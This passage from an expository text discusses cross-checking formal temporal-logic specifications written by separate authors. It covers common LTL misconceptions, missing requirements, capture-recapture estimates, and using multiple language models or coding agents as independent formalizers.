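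Facts about the physical world can go into the search in the same way. Without them, the program may return an impossible trace, such as one where the robot drives with its power off, and the client will waste time on it. But a wrong assumption about the world can hide a real disagreement. If the coordinator assumes that nobody can press reset while the siren is sounding, the search will never return a trace in which somebody does, however differently the authors treat that case.

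The specifications can also differ in their level of detail. If one author writes about brake pressure and wheel speed where another just writes "still", somebody has to define "still" in terms of pressure and speed. The authors may also disagree about how long a step lasts. If one takes a step to be a second and the other a hundredth of a second, X lightOn means that the light is on a second later in one specification and a hundredth of a second later in the other. Formulas without X avoid this problem because, as Duret-Lutz explains, repeating a state or removing a repetition never changes whether they hold. Some formulas with X share this property, and Spot can test whether a given formula does.

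Authors also need to agree on whether runs end. LTL traces are infinite, but missions and tests are not, so many engineers use a variant of LTL for finite traces. In that variant, F reset means that somebody presses reset before the run ends. If a shift ends while the robot is waiting, formula A counts the shift as a violation, even if somebody would have come the next morning, but formula B does not. Some formulas that an infinite run can satisfy can't be satisfied by any finite run. In an example from Saha and colleagues, a fact must be true at the first step and, whenever it is true, must be false one step later and true again two steps later. A warning light that blinks forever satisfies this, but one that stops can't, because every flash requires another one after it. Spot now supports both finite and infinite traces, but it can't determine which kind the authors had in mind.

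Some specification languages do not allow a complete comparison. The method of Prasad and colleagues has three requirements: the language must be able to express "A and not B", a procedure must be able to decide whether two specifications are equivalent, and a program must be able to generate examples of the difference. LTL meets all three. First-order logic, which can make statements about every object in an unlimited collection, fails the second. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a first-order formula is always true. An algorithm that decided equivalence could do this by comparing the formula with one that is trivially true.

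For such languages, people can sometimes prove by hand that two specifications are equivalent. Otherwise they have to test both on many examples. A disagreement still shows that the specifications differ, but agreement on every example doesn't prove that they are equivalent. If two specifications differ on at least 1 percent of the traces that a random generator produces, the probability that 300 of these traces all miss the difference is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Roy and Huang offer a similar guarantee for their program's final formula. Such a guarantee limits how common the remaining errors are under the chosen generator, but a dangerous situation can easily be rare enough to fall within that limit.

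Any fixed set of tests will miss some differences. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* compares a formula that requires something to happen eventually with one that requires it within *n* steps. A trace where it happens after more than *n* steps distinguishes them. But if no test waits more than 1,000 steps for a reset, the tests can't distinguish "somebody eventually presses reset" from "somebody presses reset within 1,000 steps". Longer tests only raise that limit. For two LTL formulas, a search using automata would find the difference however large *n* is.

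## Mistakes about temporal operators that many authors share

Two authors may write the same wrong LTL formula even when the source text is clear, because people tend to misunderstand a few operators in the same ways.

### Four rounds of questions about LTL

Greenman and colleagues began *Little Tricky Logic*, their 2022 study, after two of them heard a talk on planning for robots. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. To find out how common such mistakes were, they ran three written surveys and a set of interviews:

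- In 2020, 90 students in a logic course at an American university translated sentences into LTL and formulas into English, and wrote questions for each other. Their wrong answers suggested which misconceptions to test.
- In 2021, 57 students in the same course answered 19 questions about a panel with three lights.
- That summer, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL each answered nine questions from the same pool. Most of them worked in formal methods.
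- In 2022, 11 students answered questions about a locomotive while explaining their reasoning aloud.

The last three rounds also asked whether a given trace satisfies a given formula.

Translating English sentences into formulas was the hardest task. The sentences were short, such as "The Red light cannot stay on for three states in a row," but students got 47 percent of the formulas wrong in both 2021 and 2022, and the researchers got 28 percent wrong. When translating formulas into English, students got 23 and 24 percent wrong in those years, and researchers got 15 percent wrong. Participants were not supposed to use software to check what a formula meant, though it might have caught some of the errors.

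The mistakes fell into eight kinds, not counting missing parentheses, unclassifiable answers and reasonable alternative readings of the English. The table gives an example of each kind, adapted to the robot, with totals for the last three rounds.

| Mistake | Correct formula | Wrong formula | Among 398 written formulas | Among 728 verdicts on traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out "always" | G (alarm implies G still) | G (alarm implies still) | 64 | 4 |
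| Leaving some other condition unstated | F beep and G (beep implies X G (not beep)) | F (beep and X G (not beep)) | 42 | 4 |
| Using the wrong one of G, F and U, or adding one | charging U full | (G charging) U full | 25 | 0 |
| Confusing "and", "or" and "implies", or naming the wrong fact | G (alarm implies still) | G (alarm and still) | 17 | 1 |
| Applying a condition at the wrong moment | still U (reset and F docked) | (still U reset) and F docked | 17 | 8 |
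| Leaving out "eventually" | F docked | docked | 13 | 14 |
| Treating U as W | still W reset | still U reset | 2 | 40 |
| Thinking U makes the first fact stop | moving U (docked and not moving) | moving U docked | 0 | 11 |

A missing G was the most common mistake when students wrote formulas, and it appeared in answers to every question. The mistake with U looks rare in written formulas, but about half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 in the interviews, made it when they judged traces. The difference probably comes from the choice of questions, because none of the five sentences that students had to formalize called for W. Someone who thinks U doesn't require a reset can also write a correct formula by adding a redundant but harmless "and F reset". Greenman and colleagues found some misconceptions hidden in correct answers this way but didn't count them.

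### The same mistakes in other groups

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, covered two classes at a British university, a symposium of researchers, and an embedded-systems class in the United States. The American class took one survey before its lecture on LTL and another afterwards. Writing formulas was again the hardest task for every group. The British classes got 21 and 25 percent of their formulas wrong, the researchers 34 percent, and the American class 66 percent before the lecture and 63 percent on a harder set afterwards. Many of the researchers were short of time, which may explain why they did worse than the British students.

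One wrong formula turned up again and again. Asked to write that a red light is on exactly once, 14 people wrote

F (red and X G (not red))

This says only that there is a last moment when the light is on. The light may have flashed many times before that. Four of the 14 were from the symposium, where each person received two of the five writing questions at random. Only about people ten there would have seen this question, so roughly four in ten made this mistake. The numbers are tiny, but they give no reason to think that expertise prevents it. In the 2022 study, 12 of the 57 students made the same mistake, as did three of the 11 people interviewed and some of the researchers.

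The follow-up also found some new kinds of mistake. Eleven answers to the question about three red states in a row used X X X red as if it described all three states, giving G (not X X X red), which forbids red at every step from the fourth onwards. Two people described a blinking light with G (blue and X (not blue)), which no trace can satisfy because the light would have to be both on and off at the second step. A program can catch a contradiction like this without a second author's version to compare.

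*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent data from a free online tutor that the same group built. About 254 users had answered 2,261 questions, 23 percent of them wrongly. A missing G was again the most common mistake, at 29 percent of the wrong answers. That share is only a rough guide to what people would write, because users choose from a list of answers and the tutor gives them more questions on whatever they have been getting wrong.

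### Repeated mistakes in Alloy

Alloy is a specification language based on sets and relations, with temporal operators such as "always". On the teaching website Alloy4Fun, students formalize English sentences, and the site compares each attempt with a hidden correct answer. In *Right or Wrong*, Jovanovic and Sullivan (2024) analysed more than 93,000 submissions to 183 exercises by master's students at two Portuguese universities. About 42,000 submissions were valid formulas with the wrong meaning, but they had fewer than 11,000 different meanings between them, an average of about 230 wrong submissions and about 60 meanings per exercise.

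Some mistakes were very common. For the sentence "Courses must have teachers", 65 submissions required every course to have a professor, but the correct answer accepts any person who teaches it. Another exercise required that a protected file never be in the trash. A typical wrong answer left out "always", so it applied only to the first state. About a fifth of the wrong temporal formulas needed one small change. When that change was to insert a temporal operator, the operator was "always" in nearly every case.

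Other wrong answers were rare. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) counts between 33 and 312 different wrong meanings per requirement in four Alloy4Fun models, with an average of 137. This variety is consistent with the repetition, since a few mistakes can be common while many others occur once or twice. The common ones matter most for a cross-check. If 40 percent of the authors who get a sentence wrong write the same formula, and the others all write different ones, two wrong authors will write the same formula 16 percent of the time. Submissions are an imperfect guide to authors because one student may submit many attempts at the same exercise.

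### How often two authors will agree on the wrong formula

Suppose that a share *q* of authors has a misconception that determines what they write for a certain sentence, and that everyone else gets it right. As with an ambiguous sentence, two authors picked independently are then both wrong with probability *q*² and disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The published frequencies give these figures:

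| Mistake and group | *q* | Both wrong | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Exactly once", 12 of 57 students | 0.21 | 4% | 33% |
| Treating U as W, 29 of 57 students | 0.51 | 26% | 50% |
| Treating U as W, 9 of 11 students | 0.82 | 67% | 30% |

For "exactly once", adding a second author cuts the chance of ending up with the wrong formula from 21 percent to 4 percent, if the client settles every disagreement correctly.

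The figures for U are less certain because they come from people reading traces. Some who misread U there might look it up before writing a specification, which would make the true figures lower. Suppose the client wants the robot to stay still after an alarm until someone resets it, but doesn't require that anyone ever does. Two authors who both think U allows for this will write G (alarm implies (still U reset)). Their specifications will match, and both will wrongly forbid runs in which nobody resets the robot after an alarm.

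Using *q*² also assumes that the two authors are no more alike than any two people from the whole population, but authors who trained together may be. In the follow-up, only two of the 22 students in one British class misjudged a trace by treating U as W, though the comparison with the American students is loose because the questions were different. Suppose that half the authors from one course have the misconception and a tenth of those from another. In a population drawn equally from both courses, *q* is 0.3, so *q*² gives a 9 percent chance that both authors have it. If both authors always come from the same course, and each course is equally likely, the chance is the average of 0.5² and 0.1², which is 13 percent. The extra 4 percentage points are the variance of *q* between the courses, just as variance in difficulty between situations adds to shared errors in Eckhardt and Lee's model.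 If both authors come from the first course, the chance is 25 percent.

Authors can also learn a mistake directly from their training. Greenman and colleagues found the assumption behind the "exactly once" mistake in a robotics paper and in several talks, so two authors who have never met could have learned it from the same source. Prasad and colleagues suggest that language models may have picked up such misconceptions too.

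### Catching misconceptions before the comparison

An organizer can ask each author to judge a few traces as well as write the formula. A program then checks whether the formula gives the same verdicts. An author who thinks U doesn't require a reset will accept a trace in which no reset happens, but the formula they wrote with U will reject it. This conflict appears even if every other author shares the misconception.

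The traces have to be ones on which the misconception changes the result. To find them, an organizer could alter an author's draft using the online tutor's rules for producing wrong answers, such as deleting a G or changing it to F. The tutor's rule for U wouldn't work because it adds "and F reset", which leaves the formula's meaning unchanged, so both versions would give the same result on every trace. The organizer could replace U with W instead.

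There is reasonable evidence that people judge traces better than they write formulas. In the follow-up, the British students and the researchers got 2 to 8 percent of trace questions wrong and 21 to 34 percent of the formulas they wrote. Part of that gap must be due to the format, since someone who guesses a yes-or-no answer is right half the time. In *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), people with essentially no knowledge of LTL used PICK to choose between formulas from the earlier surveys. They classified a median of 13 traces when there were nine candidate formulas and eight when there were three. That is manageable for one difficult sentence, but a lot of work for every sentence in a long specification.

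Having an author judge traces won't reveal that they have misunderstood the client. An author who thinks the robot only has to stay still while the siren sounds will write a formula for that requirement and judge the traces the same way.

Organizers can also test authors beforehand with the published survey questions. Even an imperfect test would help, because the joint error depends on *q*². If a fifth of the candidates have a misconception and the test screens out three quarters of them, about 6 percent of the remaining authors will have it. The probability that two authors share the mistake then drops from 4 percent to about 0.35 percent.

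A good overall score doesn't rule out a particular misconception, however, so the organizer needs to look for each one separately. The British class of 2023 got 92 percent of the questions right on the earlier LTL survey, yet four of its 22 students then made the "exactly once" mistake. Explaining the right answer may not be enough to correct a misconception, because according to Greenman and colleagues, research on teaching suggests that direct instruction alone rarely does.

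Changing the notation has helped with at least one mistake. In the version of Alloy that the 2021 students used, X was called "after", and some wrote "Red after (not Red)", as in English. Alloy silently inserted an "and" before "after" and accepted the formula. The 2022 survey used "next_state" instead, which Greenman and colleagues think was an improvement, and Alloy's developers agreed to stop inserting "and" between terms on the same line. But most of the other mistakes appeared with words like "always" as well as with letters like G, so friendlier names won't remove them.

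Ready-made patterns might help more. An author could choose between "the robot stays still until a reset, which must happen" and "the robot stays still until a reset, if one ever happens", and software would supply the formula. Researchers have collected many such patterns from real specifications, but none of these studies measured whether the patterns reduce shared mistakes. The patterns should help with U and W, because the author chooses between them in English. They would help less when an author leaves out a condition, because the pattern for the incomplete requirement may look reasonable.

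## Cases that no author thinks of

The alarm requirement has a gap that none of the formulas so far has covered. Suppose the siren sounds while the robot is making deliveries around a hospital site and is halfway over a railway crossing. Under the requirement, it must stop there and wait, in the way of the next train. Or suppose it is lifting a patient out of bed and stops with the patient in the air. The client would want it to clear the crossing or put the patient down first. But the source text mentions neither case, and an author who pictures the robot in a corridor is unlikely to think of them. If every author writes a formula that makes the robot stop in these cases, the formulas will agree, and comparing them won't reveal the gap.

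### Why authors might share omissions

Some omissions should be more correlated across authors than any other kind of error. Authors can think of a case only if the source text or their experience suggests it. When neither does, every author misses the case (θ = 1), and adding authors doesn't help.

Omissions are also harder to detect by comparison than other mistakes, because authors who forget the crossing all leave the general rule unchanged, and their specifications don't differ there. When authors misread a sentence, they may write different wrong formulas, and a search will then find a trace on which the formulas differ.

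The traces may not be able to describe the case. If the glossary has no fact for the robot being on the crossing, a trace can show only that the siren sounded and the robot moved a few more steps before stopping. The client will probably picture a corridor too, and say that the robot broke the rule.

### Missing requirements in real systems

Missing requirements are common. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied 87 safety-related software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo, all found during integration and system testing. She traced each program fault to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process that had made the mistake likely. Apart from faults in the interfaces between components, most of the errors came from failures to recognize or understand the requirements, and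 nearly half of those involved a missing requirement.

Testing doesn't find all the gaps in requirements. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, analysed 326 problem reports from the testing of two Mars rovers and 189 highly critical reports from seven spacecraft already in flight. Engineers dealt with 160 of the testing problems by changing the flight software, and 35 of those involved a missing or incomplete requirement. They dealt with 44 of the in-flight problems the same way, and 11 of those involved a missing or incomplete requirement.

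The two shares are similar, but the missing cases were different. Testing mostly exposed subtle dependencies between components. For example, one component had to wait for a motor to finish its first move. The missing cases that appeared in flight involved failing hardware and rare events. On one mission, an outflow of debris temporarily blinded the spacecraft and made it hard to determine its position.

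Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* examines 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. NASA assessment teams judged in hindsight that extra code could have prevented 22 of them. One was in 2007, when F-22 fighters lost navigation and communication as they crossed the International Date Line. The teams rated nine of the 22 as "unknown-unknowns", which nobody could have discovered beforehand with reasonable effort. Somebody could presumably have anticipated the other 13, although Prokop stresses that the ratings are subjective.

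These figures show how often something was missing, but not whether separate authors would have left out the same things, because nobody compared separately written requirements for these systems. Prokop argues that if a system has different backup software, that software should start from different requirements, partly because so many incidents came from absent code. This would help only if the second set of authors thought of cases the first had missed, and her data can't show whether they would.

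The experiments with separately written programs come closer. Bishop blames many shared faults on gaps and ambiguities in the specifications, but he doesn't count the two separately. Where researchers did count a particular omission, only about a quarter of the authors made it. In NASA's sensor experiment they forgot the four failed checks, and in the programming competition they forgot that *i* might be larger than *j*. At that rate, two randomly chosen authors would both leave the case out 6 or 7 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the students' mistake with U and W.

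Researchers can count an omission only if they know about the case themselves, so the claim that omissions are the most correlated errors is inferred from how omissions arise. The claim is very plausible for cases outside everyone's experience, but it looks wrong for cases like the 180-degree angle, which most of Knight and Leveson's programmers remembered.

### When an omission does show

One author who remembers the crossing is enough to expose the gap. That author might write

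G (alarm implies ((still or onCrossing) U reset))

This formula lets the robot move while it is on the crossing, but requires it to be still everywhere else until somebody presses reset. Suppose the siren sounds, the robot drives off the crossing and stops, and a person then resets it. This formula allows that run, but the usual one forbids it. The formulas can be compared even though the other authors never mention onCrossing, because its value doesn't affect whether a run satisfies their formulas.

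The author does need a new fact, however. If the coordinator allows only names already in the glossary, the author may drop the exception and nobody else will hear of it. A request for a new name can be the first sign that someone has thought of a case the others missed, so the coordinator should record the request and ask the client about the case.

Comparing specifications can also reveal a case that no author thought of, if the authors treat unmentioned behaviour differently. Suppose one author lists what the robot must not do and allows everything else. Another lists the occasions when it may move, such as making a delivery or returning to its dock, and forbids movement at all other times. Neither has considered a technician who drives the robot to the workshop by remote control. A search for disagreements will still find a run in which the robot moves on an unlisted occasion, which the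 first specification allows and the second forbids. The client may remember the technician when they see this run.

An organizer could create this difference on purpose by asking one author for prohibitions and the other for permissions, but the two specifications would then disagree about many trivial things the client never mentioned. The authors would also still miss the problem at the crossing, because both would write the rule that the robot stays still after an alarm. That rule applies on the crossing, so neither specification would fall back on its default. Opposite defaults can only reveal situations that no rule covers, so they can't reveal a missing exception to a rule that both authors wrote.

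### Estimating how many cases are missing

If two authors also each list the cases that the specification has to handle, we can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many cases both missed. This method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. If most of the new batch already have marks, the population is probably not much larger than the number caught so far.

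Say one author lists 12 cases and another lists 10, with 8 in common, so that they have 14 different cases between them. The author with 10 found 8 of the other's 12, or two thirds. If that author also found two thirds of all the cases there are, the total must be 15. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases on the two lists and *m* on both, the estimate is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

This suggests that the authors have missed just one case.

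If there are ten more cases outside both authors' experience, including the crossing and the patient, neither author lists them. The lists still have 12 and 10 cases with 8 in common, so the estimate is still 15. But the true total is now 25, and the authors have missed 11 cases.

The estimate is also too low when the extra cases are merely hard to think of. If each author has a one-in-ten chance of listing each of the ten extra cases, the lists grow on average to 13 and 11 cases, and the overlap grows to 8.1. The estimate rises only to about 17.7.

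This happens for the same reason that separate authors share errors in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Let *p* be the probability that an author lists a particular case. Two similar authors working separately will each list *N* × E[*p*] cases on average, with *N* × E[*p*²] in common. Putting these averages into the formula gives an estimate of about

*N* × (E[*p*])² / E[*p*²] = *N* / (1 + Var(*p*) / (E[*p*])²)

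This equals *N* only if every case is equally easy to think of. Otherwise it is too low.

A shared source text lowers the estimate further. Suppose both authors read 6 of their 8 shared cases in that text. Without those six, the lists have 6 and 4 cases with 2 in common, which gives an estimate of 12. Adding the six back gives a total of 18 instead of 15.

### How well such estimates have worked

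Software engineers have tried capture-recapture on inspections, in which several people separately search a document for defects. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) used data from inspections of requirements documents by professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. One document, for a cash machine, was 17 pages long and had 29 known defects. Briand and colleagues took every possible group of two or more inspectors and compared each group's estimate with the known number of defects.

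The median estimates were consistently too low. No formula was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors. With three, one of the better formulas had a median error of more than 27 percent. With four or more, the formulas that accounted for some defects being harder to find than others had median errors between 5 and 16 percent, although some individual estimates were far too high.

Briand and colleagues recommended a formula called the jackknife. In its simplest form, it takes the number of different cases found by *k* people and adds (*k* − 1)/*k* for each case that only one of them found. The two authors above found 14 different cases, six of which only one of them found, so the formula gives 14 + 6/2 = 17. The ten cases that neither author listed don't affect the result either.

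*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* also reports underestimates, because software inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions. Each estimate could be corrected by the error seen in earlier inspections, but *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) reports that this has theoretical limits, which the data confirmed. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations favoured the jackknife, but that the field still needed experience of using such estimates in practice.

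These tests were also easier than finding cases that no author thinks of, because they counted only defects that somebody had found at some point. For the NASA documents, that was during later development. Missing a defect that nobody ever noticed didn't count as an error.

Two or three authors are too few for a reliable estimate, but the overlap between their lists is still useful. If lists of 12 and 10 cases had only 3 in common, the estimated total would be 40, and the authors should clearly keep looking. A large overlap is much less informative, because authors with the same blind spots will produce one too.

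The estimate is more useful when the second list comes from a different kind of source. Suppose incident reports from similar robots describe 10 relevant cases, and only 4 of them are among the authors' 14. The estimate is then 14 × 10 / 4 = 35. In 1972, Harlan Mills proposed a related check for software testing, in which someone plants known defects and counts how many the testers find. Critics objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones, but the cases in incident reports at least occurred naturally.

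### Finding cases without another author

A hazard analysis starts from possible harm and works back to what could cause it. One way to do this is to ask when each command would be dangerous to carry out. For "stop", the analyst has to think of situations where standing still could hurt someone, which leads fairly directly to the crossing and the patient. An author formalizing "the robot stays still" has little reason to ask that question. Lutz recommends identifying hazards early in requirements analysis, and NASA's software handbook treats safety analysis as an important part of that analysis for safety-critical systems.

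A checklist takes less work than writing several specifications, but it covers fewer cases. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, in *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, ask whether the software has a specified response when an input is out of range and when an expected input never arrives. For the robot, the expected input might be the reset, and a single author who asked what happens if it never comes would discover the choice between U and W without comparing specifications. But these questions are about inputs the author already knows of, so they are unlikely to make the author think of the railway.

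Simulation can produce combinations that nobody listed, such as a siren that starts halfway through a lift. But it can combine only what the modellers included, so simulating a site without its railway will not reveal a dangerous crossing. The simulation also needs a measure of harm separate from the specification, because if it checks only the formula, it will record a robot that stops in front of a train as a success. Prokop recommends random and abnormal inputs, along with tests on real hardware in realistic conditions. She asks whether a requirement should have covered the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem.

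Field data can include cases that nobody imagined. Lutz and Mikulski point out that problem reports from one system can reveal risks for future similar systems. They also found reports useful when the software had behaved correctly but surprised people. For example, one tester expected a component to reject commands sent while it was switched off, but the component carried them out when it restarted. But field data covers only events that somebody reported, so a new kind of robot will have little of it.

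Domain specialists can often name a missing case within minutes. A railway worker would ask about the crossing, and a nurse would ask about the patient. But the nurse may never think of trains, so the organizer has to know which specialists to invite. A list of everywhere the robot goes and everything it handles would help the organizer choose them.

None of these studies compares the methods on the same system, so any ranking of the methods is a judgement. For the robot, it makes sense to start with a hazard analysis, because the analyst has to consider when stopping is dangerous, even if no such accident has happened. Specialists can then answer questions that the analyst can't, and simulation and field data can test the result.

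This work is harder when the authors are kept apart. Lutz recommends that teams communicate informally and that they identify and track hazards across team boundaries. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* names limited communication channels and poor information flow among the factors common to several accidents. A reasonable compromise is to have each author write a formula and a list of cases alone, and then bring the authors and specialists together to look for hazards. The coordinator already has the separate versions by then, so the discussion can't make them more alike.

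Some cases will escape all of these methods. Lutz therefore also recommends requirements for how the software should behave in unexpected conditions. The natural fallback for a robot is to stop and call for help, but stopping on the crossing is dangerous, so this fallback needs a hazard analysis as well.

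## Language models as independent authors

A language model can translate a requirement into a formula in seconds, a task researchers call autoformalization. An organizer who can barely afford a second human author can therefore afford ten machine-written versions. The value of the extra versions depends on how often they contain the same mistakes.

### Accepting the most common translation

One way to use many translations is consensus autoformalization:

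1. Give the requirement and the glossary to one or more language models and collect several translations. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so even a single model can produce different formulas from the same text.
2. Put equivalent formulas in the same group, using a program that can prove equivalence.
3. Divide the size of the largest group by the number of translations. The result is the consensus score.
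4. If the score reaches a threshold, accept a formula from that group. Otherwise abstain or ask a person.

Suppose seven of ten translations of the alarm requirement use U and three use W, so the score is 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, the system accepts U, and nobody asks the client whether a person must eventually press reset. With a threshold of 0.8, the system shows a person the run where nobody ever presses reset. A low threshold therefore makes the system work like a majority vote rather than the cross-check it would be with a threshold of 1.

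The grouping has to use the formulas themselves. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) points out that a wrong formula can lead a solver to the same answer as the right one, but some systems compare only the answers.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, had GPT-4 translate each mathematics problem into a formal statement ten times, used automated provers to group equivalent translations, and picked one from the largest group. On 488 olympiad-level problems, 41.1 percent of the translations picked this way were correct, compared with 32.9 percent when GPT-4 ranked the candidates itself. In a second set, accuracy rose from 48 to 57 percent on medium-difficulty problems but stayed at 24 percent on the hardest ones. Choosing the largest group can't help if the most common translation is wrong. The method also always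 outputs a formula, even when all ten candidates differ.

Amazon Web Services sells a system that does abstain. It checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. An, Bayless and colleagues describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The system first turns the policy into formal rules. Three language models then separately translate each chatbot answer into logic, and a solver checks whether the translations support the same claim. By default, all three must do so. If they don't, the system reports an ambiguity and shows two of the translations with a scenario that fits one but not the other, the equivalent of a distinguishing trace.

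In a test with 1,689 decisions, the system approved 344 answers when it used a single translation, and 27 of those approvals were wrong. When all three translations had to agree, it approved 179 answers, of which 10 were wrong. The share of approvals that were wrong fell only from 7.8 to 5.6 percent, while the system lost almost half of its correct approvals. The main reported measure, "soundness", rose from 98.4 to 99.4 percent, but it is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a system that never approved anything would score 100 percent. An and colleagues acknowledge this and also report the share of valid answers that the system approved.

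The improvement may have been modest partly because only the translation of the answer was repeated. The formal rules existed in one version, so any mistake in them affected all three translations. In a separate case study on an airline's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the rules, and wrong approvals fell from two in 62 tests to none. The sample was small, and the people had seen some of the tests while making their corrections.

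### Unanimous but wrong translations

The most relevant test for temporal requirements is in *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which had GPT-5.2 translate each instruction five times into signal temporal logic, a language that resembles LTL but adds time limits and numerical measurements. When the five translations were not all equivalent, 77.8 percent were wrong, compared with 37.5 percent when they were. Disagreement was therefore a good warning sign, but agreement did not reliably show that a translation was correct.

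Those unanimous errors made up about 27 percent of all the instructions in the calibration set. Even a threshold of 1 would accept them, so no threshold on the consensus score could limit accepted but wrong formulas to 10 percent of instructions. Wang and colleagues added a second score, for which one language model translates the formula back into English and another judges whether the result matches the original instruction. With both scores, the system could meet the 10 percent limit while accepting about a third of the instructions. In LTL, where GPT-5.2 got between 50 and 65 percent of translations wrong, the system could meet the limit only by abstaining every time.

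The 37.5 percent figure probably overstates the rate of real mistakes. In the benchmark, 114 instructions appear with conflicting "correct" formulas, so some of the errors are ambiguities. The program that compared formulas relied on a few rewriting rules, so it may have marked some equivalent formulas as different. A newer model might also make fewer mistakes. But the true figure would have to be many times lower for unanimity alone to be good evidence for a safety requirement.

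### Coding agents repeat the 1986 experiment

All five translations in that test came from one model, and the obvious remedy is to use different models. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tried this on Knight and Leveson's missile-launch task in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it write files, run programs and correct its own errors. The study used five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, with 23 models in total. Each model wrote the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal, giving 69 combinations of model and language.

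The agents received the original specification and the same kind of help that the students had, including fifteen worked examples. As in 1986, each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and 48 did. Twelve of the other 21 were never finished, five crashed and four gave wrong outputs. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of their own reference program.

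Individually the programs were very good, and 27 of them never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if they failed independently. That ratio is much lower than the tenfold excess among the students, but one bad program distorts it. That program failed on 10,469 inputs, often enough to coincide with other programs' failures by chance, and it accounts for about three quarters of the expected 115. Without it, about 31 joint failures would be expected, and the programs still have 429, about 14 times as many.

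Nearly all of these joint failures had one cause. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points form a long, flat triangle, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circle through all three can be far larger. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed together on the same 419 inputs. These programs came from several vendors' models and included all three languages.

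Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This seems right for a rarer fault, in which two ways of measuring an angle gave different results under limited precision. It seems wrong for the circle error, because "fit inside a circle" is not ambiguous. That error is more like the one about points on a straight line in the original experiment, where programmers understood the question but got the geometry wrong.

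Voting still reduced the average number of failed inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But much of that gain came from outvoting the one bad program. Among the other 47, the counts imply that the average falls only from about 173 to about 123. A vote among three programs goes wrong on the 419 inputs if at least two of them have the circle fault, as in 31 percent of possible groups. Comparing the three programs' outputs misses the fault only if all three have it, as in 5 percent of groups.

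None of the admitted Codex programs failed, so pairing any faulty program with one of them would have exposed the fault. But an organizer couldn't have known beforehand which vendor to choose, and with one program per combination, the result may be partly due to luck.

### Mixing models, languages and prompts

In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) varied these choices one at a time. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three prompt styles and five attempts per combination. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then checked whether the rest failed on the same inputs. For an average problem, about two thirds of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. The dependence was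 stronger on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size.

They also calculated what fraction of the gain expected from independent failures a majority vote achieved. If a vote among three programs that fail independently would be ten points more reliable than one program, and a vote among the actual three is four points more reliable, the fraction is 0.4. The table compares groups in which all the programs share a model, a language or a prompt with groups in which they don't.

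| What the programs share or vary | Three programs, same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, same | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most. Mixing languages helped a little, much as van der Meulen found for human programmers, and changing the prompt hardly mattered, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. These results are a reason for caution about methods such as *Draft-and-Prune*, in which Ni, Liang and colleagues have a model draft several plans in ordinary language and then formalize each one. Different plans may add more variety than different prompts do, but they all come from the same model.

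Even mixed groups achieved less than half of the possible gain, and no combination did better than the best single model. The strongest pair reached a reliability of 0.97, while one of its members, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 alone. An organizer who can't ask the client about disagreements may therefore do better using only the best model.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, which was to decide whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They used only overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. The different failure patterns would be useful in a cross-check, because the versions' outputs would still differ. They would mislead only someone who took them as a sign of different reasoning.

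The study left out the largest models available and problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed. The problems it used were also stated precisely, with one correct behaviour each. Requirements in ordinary language are usually less clear, so models have more opportunity to misread them in the same way.

### When two models are both wrong

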